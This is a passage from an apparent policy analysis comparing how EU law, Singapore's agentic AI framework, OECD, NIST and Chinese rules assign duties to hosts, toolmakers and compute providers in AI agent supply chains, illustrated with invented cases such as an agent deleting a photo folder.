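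A host that changes a model could become a provider. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the FAQ summarises, the change must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 600 Nvidia H100 processors 90 days, based on the figures that Heim and colleagues used. Quantizing a model takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

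The one-third rule protects small firms that fine-tune models, but it is a poor measure of a host's effect on an agent, because a host can break tool calls by using the wrong template, without changing the weights. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

A host also becomes the provider of an AI system if it adds a chat window or builds an agent and sells the result under its own name. Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the European market for its model, a firm that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the Union counts as the model's provider. It is less clear how this applies to a host that sells only access to the model.

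A host that has no role under the Act, and so no duty to make an agent safe, may still have to help stop that agent. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that national authorities can in some circumstances ask online services and other third parties to restrict the interface through which people access an AI system.

### Article 25

Article 25 of the Act deals with the supply chain. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, another party takes on a provider's duties if it does one of three things:

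- It puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

For example, an employer might use a general office agent to rank job applicants. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

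A host could conceivably take on a provider's duties by the second route. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system complies. If a host halves the numerical precision of the model inside a recruitment agent without notice, the agent may no longer be as accurate as its provider declared. But the host has altered a component it supplies and may not know that the agent exists, so a court might well refuse to make it responsible for the whole system.

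Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process used in the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* mentions suppliers involved in training, testing and integration, so the rule could cover a calendar service, a model host and a contractor like Irregular. A compute provider also supplies a "service", but nobody has established whether renting out chips is enough for the rule to apply.

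Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the requirement for a written agreement, so the volunteers behind a program like vLLM don't have to sign contracts with every company that downloads it. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A firm that builds a recruitment agent on the downloaded weights of such a model therefore seems to need a written agreement with the model's developer, which may not know the firm exists. The model's licence might count as that agreement, but standard licences rarely promise technical help.

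By European standards, the duty to have an agreement is also weakly enforced. The Act's main list of fines for operators, as adopted in 2024, covers breaches by providers, deployers, importers and others, but does not mention Article 25's written agreements. A provider without the right information may fail its other duties and be fined. A supplier that refuses to cooperate may lose the customer, but it is less clear what it risks under the Act.

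### High-risk systems and the new dates

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas such as education, employment or the administration of justice. The scheduling assistant is in neither group.

A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its user can give it almost any task. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a disclaimer alone would not be enough if the same materials showed that those uses were feasible and foreseeable.

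The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the later deadlines first among the changes businesses should note.

| Date | What begins |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
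| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

No supplier therefore has to sign an agreement under Article 25 until December 2027 at the earliest.

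### Security and manipulated input

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Its examples include tampering with training data and feeding a model inputs designed to make it fail. The latter fits prompt injection well. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to faults that arise when they interact with people or other systems. This rule would cover a badly worded email from an honest conference organiser.

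Both duties fall on the provider. The Act sensibly imposes no duties on the person who wrote the email. It also imposes none directly on the company that relayed a poisoned tool description, though that is more debatable.

The Act sets further security rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must test the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

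This last duty affects data centres indirectly. A developer that rents its machines can't control the building's physical security, so it has to obtain that protection from the compute provider by contract. The provider's role then resembles the security role that Heim and colleagues proposed for compute providers, except that the developer answers to the regulator.

### Laws written with clouds in mind

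Other European laws give hosts and compute providers duties of their own, whether or not their machines run AI.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A cloud company or model host that handles an app's data under the app firm's instructions is usually a processor. It must have a contract with the controller, follow the controller's instructions, and keep the data secure. It can bring in another processor only with the controller's permission.

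If personal data leaks or disappears, the processor must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR lets anyone harmed claim compensation from either company. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions.

NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers cloud and data-centre companies, among other businesses. Those of medium size or larger must manage security risks, including risks from their own suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under the detailed rules for cloud providers, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes is significant, so the AWS failure of October 2025 would have qualified.

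A subtle fault is less likely to qualify. Under the same rules, damage to the integrity of data counts if someone caused it maliciously or if it affects more than 5% of the service's users in the Union. A setting that garbles one tool call in a thousand could stay in place for weeks without reaching the 5% threshold, or without the host noticing that it had.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. These firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers and include specified terms in the contracts, such as help during an incident and a plan for ending the arrangement. The firms remain fully responsible for their own compliance.

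DORA also gives financial supervisors direct powers over suppliers that many firms depend on. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was a specialist AI developer. Supervisors can demand information from these companies, inspect their premises and recommend changes. A company that withholds information can face daily penalties, and if it ignores a recommendation, supervisors can ultimately make banks stop using it.

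DORA comes closer than the other laws here to treating the compute provider as a party in its own right. It can do so because it covers a single industry and supervisors chose a short list of companies. A list of every host, tool maker and marketplace behind consumer agents would be far longer and change often.

### Liability for defective software

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The revised directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage that their defective products cause, even if they were not careless.

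Software now counts as a product, even if it runs in the cloud and never reaches the customer's computer. Compensation now covers destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner uses the data for professional purposes. Under this law, the consultant could therefore claim for lost holiday photographs but not for her lost client files.

Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer had allowed it to be integrated. A component can be a "related service", meaning a digital service that is integrated into or connected to a product and without which the product could not perform one of its functions. An agent cannot work without its model, so a service that hosts the model seems to fit this definition closely.

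A manufacturer's liability stays the same even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If an attacker's email makes a defective agent delete a customer's files, the customer can claim the full loss from the agent's manufacturer. If a related service under the manufacturer's control made the product defective after it was sold, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the product was fine at the time of sale.

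Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity. A firm that puts the software into its own product is liable for any defects in it.

### A lost photo album

An invented case shows how these laws fit together. A small firm sells consumers a subscription to an agent that tidies their photo libraries. The firm accesses the agent's open-weight model through a host, which rents its chips from a cloud company. The host then switches on a faulty setting that drops the last field of some tool calls.

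The agent writes an order to delete duplicates from a folder called "2019", but the last field, which limits the order to duplicates, disappears. The order still looks valid, so the storage tool deletes the whole folder. A customer with no backup loses 4,000 family photographs.

| Party | AI Act | GDPR | Revised product liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App firm | Provider, but not of a high-risk system | Probably controller | Manufacturer, liable for the full loss |
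| Host | Probably no role | Processor | Probably liable as maker of a component |
| Cloud company | No role | Possibly the host's own processor | Unclear |
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | No role in handling the photographs | Liable only for a defect in the model, and perhaps exempt |
| Customer | No role, because the use is private | May claim compensation | May claim compensation |

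The AI Act gives the customer almost no help, because it creates no private right to sue and its rules on robustness and written agreements don't cover a photo app. NIS2 may require the host to report the fault if it affected enough users, but the report would go to the authorities. DORA would matter only if the app firm's customer were a bank.

Under the GDPR, photographs of identifiable people are personal data, and their accidental loss is a breach. Once the host knows that its fault has caused such a loss, it must tell the app firm, which may have to tell the regulator and the customer. The host's liability for compensation depends on whether a bad parser setting is a failure of security. The host could argue that it handled only the text of a request and never touched the storage that held the photographs.

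Product liability gives the customer the best claim, but several parts of that claim are untested. The first is how much safety a person can expect of photo software. Deleting a whole folder instead of only the duplicates looks like a clear defect, but a mistake such as discarding the sharper of two similar pictures would be harder to judge.

The value of the loss is also uncertain. The customer can claim the cost of restoring the files. If nobody can restore them, the remaining loss is mostly distress, and each country decides whether its law compensates for it.

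The host would probably try to blame the app's design. A component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and a storage tool that deletes everything when a field is missing is badly designed. The app firm could have made the tool reject incomplete orders, or kept deleted pictures in a bin for 30 days. A court could reasonably find both companies liable, and the customer could then recover the full amount from either.

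The cloud company's position is the least clear. The agent needs chips as much as it needs a model. But the directive's explanatory text excludes ordinary internet access from related services, and renting out a bare server is somewhat similar. The question hardly matters here because the chips worked correctly, but it would matter if a faulty processor had changed the tool call.

The customer, who sees only an empty folder, would struggle to prove any of this alone. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, courts can presume that the product is defective. They can also relax the burden of proof when a case is too technically complex for the claimant. An app firm that keeps no record of the tool calls it receives from its host will find it hard to show where the fault arose.

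The app firm's hardest problem may be recovering its money from the host. If the fault hits 5,000 customers and each claims €400 for data recovery, the firm owes €2 million. The host's terms might limit its liability to the last three months' fees, say €6,000. That limit may apply to the app firm's claim against the host, though it can't reduce what the host owes the customers. Customers who know only the app's name will sue the app firm, so a small company could bear most of the cost of the host's mistake.

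The release date could also change the result, because the 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market before the new one applies. Lawyers long disputed whether the old directive covered software. It is uncertain how courts will treat an app released in early 2026 and updated every week. A large enough update may count as a new product, but a minor one probably won't.

Each member state must also pass its own law to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. Governments are often late with such laws. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline for NIS2, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states for not reporting that they had fully written it into national law. Consumers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so consumers in a country without the new law would have to rely on their contract with the app firm or on older rules,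 which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### How often does a supplier appear in the record?

If hosts and component makers often contributed to harm, records of AI incidents might be expected to show it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used the AI Act's categories to record who provided and deployed the system in each of thousands of incidents. The study examines whether companies warn investors in American financial filings about the harms their AI causes, so it deals with suppliers only in passing.

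Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases. For 1,901 of them, a company that provided or deployed the system had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, none of the filings by the companies involved mentioned that type of risk, either before or after the incident.

Language models did most of the coding, and human checks on samples agreed closely with them. Two models that coded the same incidents agreed more consistently on the provider than on the deployer. Their scores were 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even with written definitions, it can be difficult to identify the deployer, meaning the party that was using the system under its own authority.

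In one case, hackers got Meta's support chatbot to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. One database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues, following the Act, count Meta as both provider and deployer and leave the hackers out. Their classification is more useful because Meta could fix the chatbot, and the hackers were unlikely to comply with duties such as filing a risk assessment.

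The coders also identified an "upstream provider" for each incident, meaning the supplier of the part that failed or through which the harm came. The main analysis excludes these suppliers. Allmendinger and colleagues included them as a check, which added only 53 incidents, mostly through Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The share of incidents whose risk type did not appear in any filing rose only from 50.0% to 50.1%.

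Those 53 incidents make up under 3% of the enlarged total, but this is not an estimate of how often suppliers contribute to harm. It leaves out suppliers that file nothing in the United States, such as OpenAI, and incidents already in the sample because of another company. The coders also relied on databases and press reports, whose writers may rarely learn of a supplier's involvement. A journalist who wrote about the lost photo album would name the app, might name the model, and would probably never learn that the host had changed a setting.

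The companies in the study had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, compared with 24% where they only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI. They add that a provider can change how a system behaves without telling the firms that use it. A host can also do this.

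Companies reported the incident in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Researchers will still depend largely on the press unless the authorities publish what they learn about suppliers.

### Does the Act need more roles?

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act's roles fit agents badly. Toolmakers are central to what an agent can do, but they are not providers of the model or the system. The Act relies on contracts to cover them, and voluntary model terms from the Commission's AI Office may not produce the cooperation that agents need. A firm that has to manage an agent's risks may also need technical means to monitor or override it, which a supplier's documents can't provide.

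The paper's first remedy, a modest one, is for the AI Office or another central body to combine the information that companies already have to submit under the Act. This would help regulators notice, for example, that ten separate complaints involved the same connector. However, the AI Office would need enough staff to read all of this information, and in late 2025 it reportedly had 125 for all its work.

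*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, agrees that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles defined in the Act. But it points out that the rules on cooperation extend beyond operators to the suppliers of a high-risk system, so a party can have duties under the Act without being an operator.

Others consider the existing categories broad enough. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, reads the definition of operator as covering all entities that exercise control over AI systems. On that view, a supplier without a role under the Act has no control over the system, so leaving it out does no harm. This argument is convincing for the owner of the chips but weak for a host, which can change an agent's behaviour with one setting.

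*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into a new set of categories: developers of foundation models, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. It builds on principles that include control and foreseeability. A host that serves someone else's model unchanged fits none of the four categories, although the principle of control would clearly apply to it.

The better defence of the AI Act is that other laws already apply to hosts. Product liability gives a host a reason to test its service, the GDPR requires it to report lost data, and NIS2 requires larger cloud providers to manage their security. Adding a role for hosts to the Act could duplicate these duties and give small firms more paperwork.

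But these laws mostly deal with damage, personal data and security. None of them clearly requires the host of an ordinary consumer agent to disclose its settings to the app firm or announce changes to them. In the photo case, if the host had announced that it was about to change its parser, the app firm could have tested the deletion tool that afternoon. Such a duty could apply to every host, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

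## Singapore's framework for AI agents and other longer lists of actors

Singapore's guidance on AI agents gives toolmakers a role of their own, unlike the European Union's AI Act. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. It is now at version 1.5. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

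### Six roles in Singapore

IMDA describes a simplified value chain with six roles: model developers, platform providers, system providers or app developers, tooling providers, deployers and end users. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both the system provider and the deployer.

The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, and nearly all of its advice is for them. A deployer should divide the work among its own staff. Its leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set basic safeguards and try to break them, and employees who use the agents complete training and report faults. Users also need enough information to hold the deployer accountable. The framework has no such list of tasks for the first four roles in the chain.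 IMDA addresses those companies only through what the deployer should ask of them.

Version 1.5 separates platform providers from system providers and app developers, who previously shared a role. IMDA doesn't explain the change, but its case study of OpenClaw suggests a reason. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for personal assistants that people control through chat apps such as Telegram. It came out with limited security controls and permissive default settings. If a shop adapts it to answer customers and the agent reveals one customer's address to another, the platform's defaults may be at fault, or the shop may have failed to tighten them. A single role for both parties would make it harder to say which should have acted.

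The chain does not include compute providers or model hosts, although a host that also sells software for building agents might count as a platform provider. People harmed by an agent have no role either, but IMDA treats harm to them as a risk that the deployer should manage. Its examples include leaked personal data, unfair hiring decisions and agents that overwhelm another organisation's systems with requests.

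For a fuller list, IMDA refers readers to *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a discussion paper by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the research organisation FAR.AI. Its table lists security roles for 12 kinds of party, including regulators, academics and firms that test AI systems. The text says infrastructure providers should "enforce hard limits and traceability", but the table has no row for them.

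### Relying on contracts

IMDA advises deployers to specify in their contracts who is responsible for what, especially in security, performance and data protection. It also advises them to ask vendors to disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data, and to provide features such as logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. If a vendor refuses, the deployer can look for another vendor, build its own agent or give the vendor's agent less access to sensitive data.

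The last of these doesn't depend on the vendor's agreement. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, uses office software with built-in agents from several vendors. By default, MSD confines each agent to its vendor's products, because the vendor may not have tested what happens when the agent acts on other systems.

Getting a vendor to accept responsibility is harder. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents, mostly terms of service, from nine providers of AI coding assistants. Two researchers separately sorted the clauses by subject, including ownership, liability and data use. The providers generally gave users rights in the assistant's output and made them responsible for checking that it was correct and legal.

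Several of the terms go further and protect the vendor from losses or claims that its customers cause. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of its platform. Cursor's users must defend the company against claims that arise from unauthorised use, violations of the law or material they submitted. Clauses like these don't give deployers the protection from vendors' failures that IMDA wants contracts to provide.

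Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. A programmer who had paid $60 and lost $5,000 worth of work to an agent could recover at most $100, if a court upheld the limit. The same terms define "actions" to include operating software and interacting with other systems, so they cover agents that do more than suggest code.

OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over its models' output. The protection excludes test versions, and it doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. The condition about safety features is fair when the customer could have used them, and it gives the customer a reason to use them.

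These documents are a limited test of IMDA's advice. They cover only coding assistants, and some are consumer terms that a firm building a product on the same model wouldn't sign. They are also the terms that providers publish, and a firm might negotiate different ones.

### What a small deployer can negotiate

A small firm can expect to have less influence over those terms than a bank. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* observes that large business customers can have notable influence over the companies that supply models and infrastructure, while individual consumers mostly have influence as a group. It also notes that an app built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. A small app firm therefore can't easily threaten to switch suppliers.

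The firm behind the scheduling assistant can still choose between suppliers and their published plans, and perhaps pay more for a business contract with better protection. It might negotiate special terms with a small calendar company that wants its business. It probably can't get a large model developer to raise its liability limit, open its servers to inspection or promise a month's notice of every change to the model. It can refuse to connect the assistant to confidential files, but some customers may then not want it.

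In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recognises that small firms may struggle to influence their business partners. It encourages them to share costs and information through industry groups, within the limits of competition law, and encourages larger companies to help them. If fifty app firms asked a host to announce changes to its parser, they would be harder to ignore than one firm, but the host could still refuse because the guidance is not binding.

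### Six frameworks compared

The OECD's guidance has the widest range of commercial actors. It sorts companies into three groups by what they do:

- Suppliers of inputs include compute and cloud providers, chip makers, data labellers, app stores and investors.
- A second group designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems.
- A third group uses AI in its own business, whether or not it is a technology company.

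The OECD says the groups are neither rigid nor exclusive. It expects companies in all three to look for and deal with harm they might cause, although most of its examples concern the second group. It calls people affected by AI "stakeholders" and says companies should consult them and, where appropriate, help them obtain a remedy. These stakeholders can also complain to a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the OECD's standards and handles alleged breaches. The guidance is separate from legal liability.

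The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in 2023. NIST sorts people and organisations by task, such as design, testing, deployment or procurement. Its list includes third parties that supply data, models or services to another organisation, as well as affected individuals and communities, who may never use the system.

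China has attached legal duties to a broad class of suppliers. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which took effect in January 2023, regulate online services that use AI to generate or edit text, images, sound or video. Besides the companies that offer these services and their users, the rules name "technical supporters", meaning organisations and individuals that provide technical support for a service.

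A technical supporter must protect its training data, review its algorithms periodically and cooperate with inspections. If it supplies a tool that generates or edits faces or voices, it must assess the tool's security or have a professional body do so. The authorities can ask it to suspend services that pose a serious security risk, and it can be punished for breaking the rules. App stores' duties include checking a service's security assessment and removing services that break the rules.

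A model host would easily fit the definition of a technical supporter. A company that rents out bare servers might fit too, but it has no training data to protect or algorithm to review. The rules were also written more for fabricated content than for agents. They could apply to emails an assistant writes, but they don't specifically address a room it books by mistake.

The table compares who appears in each framework. "Duty" means a legal obligation, as opposed to a recommendation.

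| Framework | Main roles | Compute provider | Tool provider | People affected | Does being named bring a duty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's white paper | Model developer, system deployer, user | Mentioned in passing | Only as an interacting third party | Only as interacting third parties | No |
| EU AI Act | Six kinds of operator, plus developers of general-purpose models | No | As a supplier to a high-risk system | Yes, with limited rights | Yes, depending on the role and the system |
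| IMDA | Model developer, platform provider, system provider or app developer, tooling provider, deployer, end user | No | Yes | Not in the value chain | No |
| NIST | Groups based on tasks, plus third parties and end users | Not separately | As a third party | Yes | No |
| OECD | Suppliers of inputs, companies that build or operate AI, business users | Yes | As a supplier of code or software | Yes, as stakeholders | No |
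| Chinese central government | Service provider, technical supporter, user, app store | Possibly, as a technical supporter | Possibly, as a technical supporter | They can complain to the service provider | Yes |

The OECD names compute providers most clearly but can't compel them to act, and the AI Act, which is backed by fines, leaves them out. A party's presence on a list is therefore a poor guide to what will happen if it does nothing.

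Legal force also has a drawback. The Chinese rules require services to "adhere to the correct political direction", and the power to have a service suspended extends to the suppliers behind it. A government that gives duties to every supplier gains more places at which it can stop fraud but also silence critics.

### What someone downstream might need

Most of these frameworks start from the companies and what they do. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* also considers what an injured party might need and distinguishes four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces it before it happens. The study applies them to an AI supply chain in healthcare under three imagined market structures, because the power to respond depends on both who controls the market and who caused the harm.

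Suppose a clinic's booking agent keeps cancelling a patient's appointments because a connector confuses her with someone else. The clinic can provide recourse by switching the agent off, and only the clinic can give her a new appointment. The connector's maker may be the only party able to fix the mix-up permanently. The clinic's insurer might pay compensation. If the model host's settings contributed to the error, the host could have helped prevent it, but it can do nothing for her now.

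Listing only the clinic would give the patient someone to call, which is what she needs most that morning. But it would not give the connector's maker any duty to correct the fault, and the next clinic's patients might have the same trouble. The study also includes infrastructure providers among its six types of participant because nearly every AI product depends on them. That dependence is a good reason to expect reliable service from them, but it isn't evidence that they could have prevented a mistaken cancellation.

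### How long should a list be?

A short list of responsible parties is hardest to defend when a party on it can't find out what it needs to know. IMDA holds deployers accountable but acknowledges that a vendor's agent can be difficult to observe and control. A deployer may not know what information the agent relies on or where it stores conversations. Treude describes a similar problem for users. Terms of service rely on users being able to check an agent's work, which becomes harder as the agent does more of the work on its own.

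IMDA answers that a deployer can decline to use a product it can't see into. If enough deployers did this, vendors would have to disclose more. The argument depends on a more open product being available and on customers being able to wait for one. A firm whose competitors have all adopted an opaque agent may feel that it has no alternative and can't wait.

Long lists of actors can also leave responsibility unclear. *Securing Agentic AI* calls on vendors to set safe limits on what people delegate to agents, business buyers to write safeguards into their contracts, in-house developers to restrict what agents can do, and end users to avoid unsafe delegation. When an assistant sends a confidential agenda to the wrong client, each of them can say that someone else should have set the limit. Even with twelve rows of roles, the paper acknowledges that responsibility for failures is still unclear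 between developers, deployers and vendors.

A long list of actors can also burden people who control very little. China's definition of a technical supporter includes individuals and sets no minimum size. A student who supplies a voice-editing tool to an online service would have to arrange a security assessment, even if she did not know how the service's customers used the tool. A large company could afford the assessment, but the student might stop supplying the tool. That could prevent some fraud, but it would also take the tool away from people who have lost their voices.

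These objections apply mainly to lists that give every party the same kind of duty. The OECD partly avoids this by asking whether a company causes a harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it through a business relationship. The effort expected of the company depends on that involvement, its size and how severe the harm is, so a chip maker and an app firm can be on the same list without having to do the same things.

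### Duties based on control and knowledge

A regulator could go further and ignore titles. Reed and colleagues favour a similar approach, based on what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. A company would have a duty because it could change a setting or knew about a fault, regardless of its title in a contract.

Organisations can start with the advice in *Securing Agentic AI*, which is to separate the controls they can enforce themselves from those they must delegate to another party and those they can only verify, for example through an audit. The scheduling firm can enforce an approval step before the assistant sends anything. It has to delegate repairs of the model to another party. It can only verify the host's settings, by testing them itself or paying someone else to.

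This approach fits the parties' actual positions better than any of the six lists. The firm would be responsible for a missing approval step, the developer for a known weakness it left unfixed, and the host for a setting it changed without telling anyone. The owner of the chips would have no duty unless it had altered something or learned of the harm.

A rule based on control is also much less certain. A company can usually tell from its products whether it is an "importer" or an "app store", but it may not learn whether it had "control" until a court decides. Several parties can have partial control, and *Securing Agentic AI* points out that control can shift over time in agents that learn from data. Insurers would find such duties harder to price. Small firms would need legal advice that large ones already have, so a rule intended to spare them could cost them more.

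Duties based on knowledge can also reward ignorance, because a host that never tests its parser won't learn that it is faulty. The law can instead base the duty on what a careful host would have known, but people will then argue about how much testing a careful host does.

Treude suggests making responsibility easier to establish by attaching it to recorded events. In software work, these might be starting a task, approving a plan, carrying out a change and releasing the result. A log would show who did each one. But a person who approves 200 requests a day may be clicking without reading. IMDA warns that people come to trust a system too much after it has performed well, and recommends monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent. If a reviewer approves every payment within a second, the log shows that she approved them, but the employer who gave her 200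 payments to check may deserve more of the blame.

Regulators can recover some certainty by tying a duty to a feature anyone can check. The Chinese requirement for a security assessment depends partly on whether a tool generates or edits faces or voices, so a supplier can know before release whether it applies. A similar rule for agents might cover any tool that can spend money or delete files. It would cover some harmless tools and miss some dangerous ones, such as a calendar connector that only reads appointments but passes them to a stranger. But the maker of a payment tool would know before release that the rule applied.
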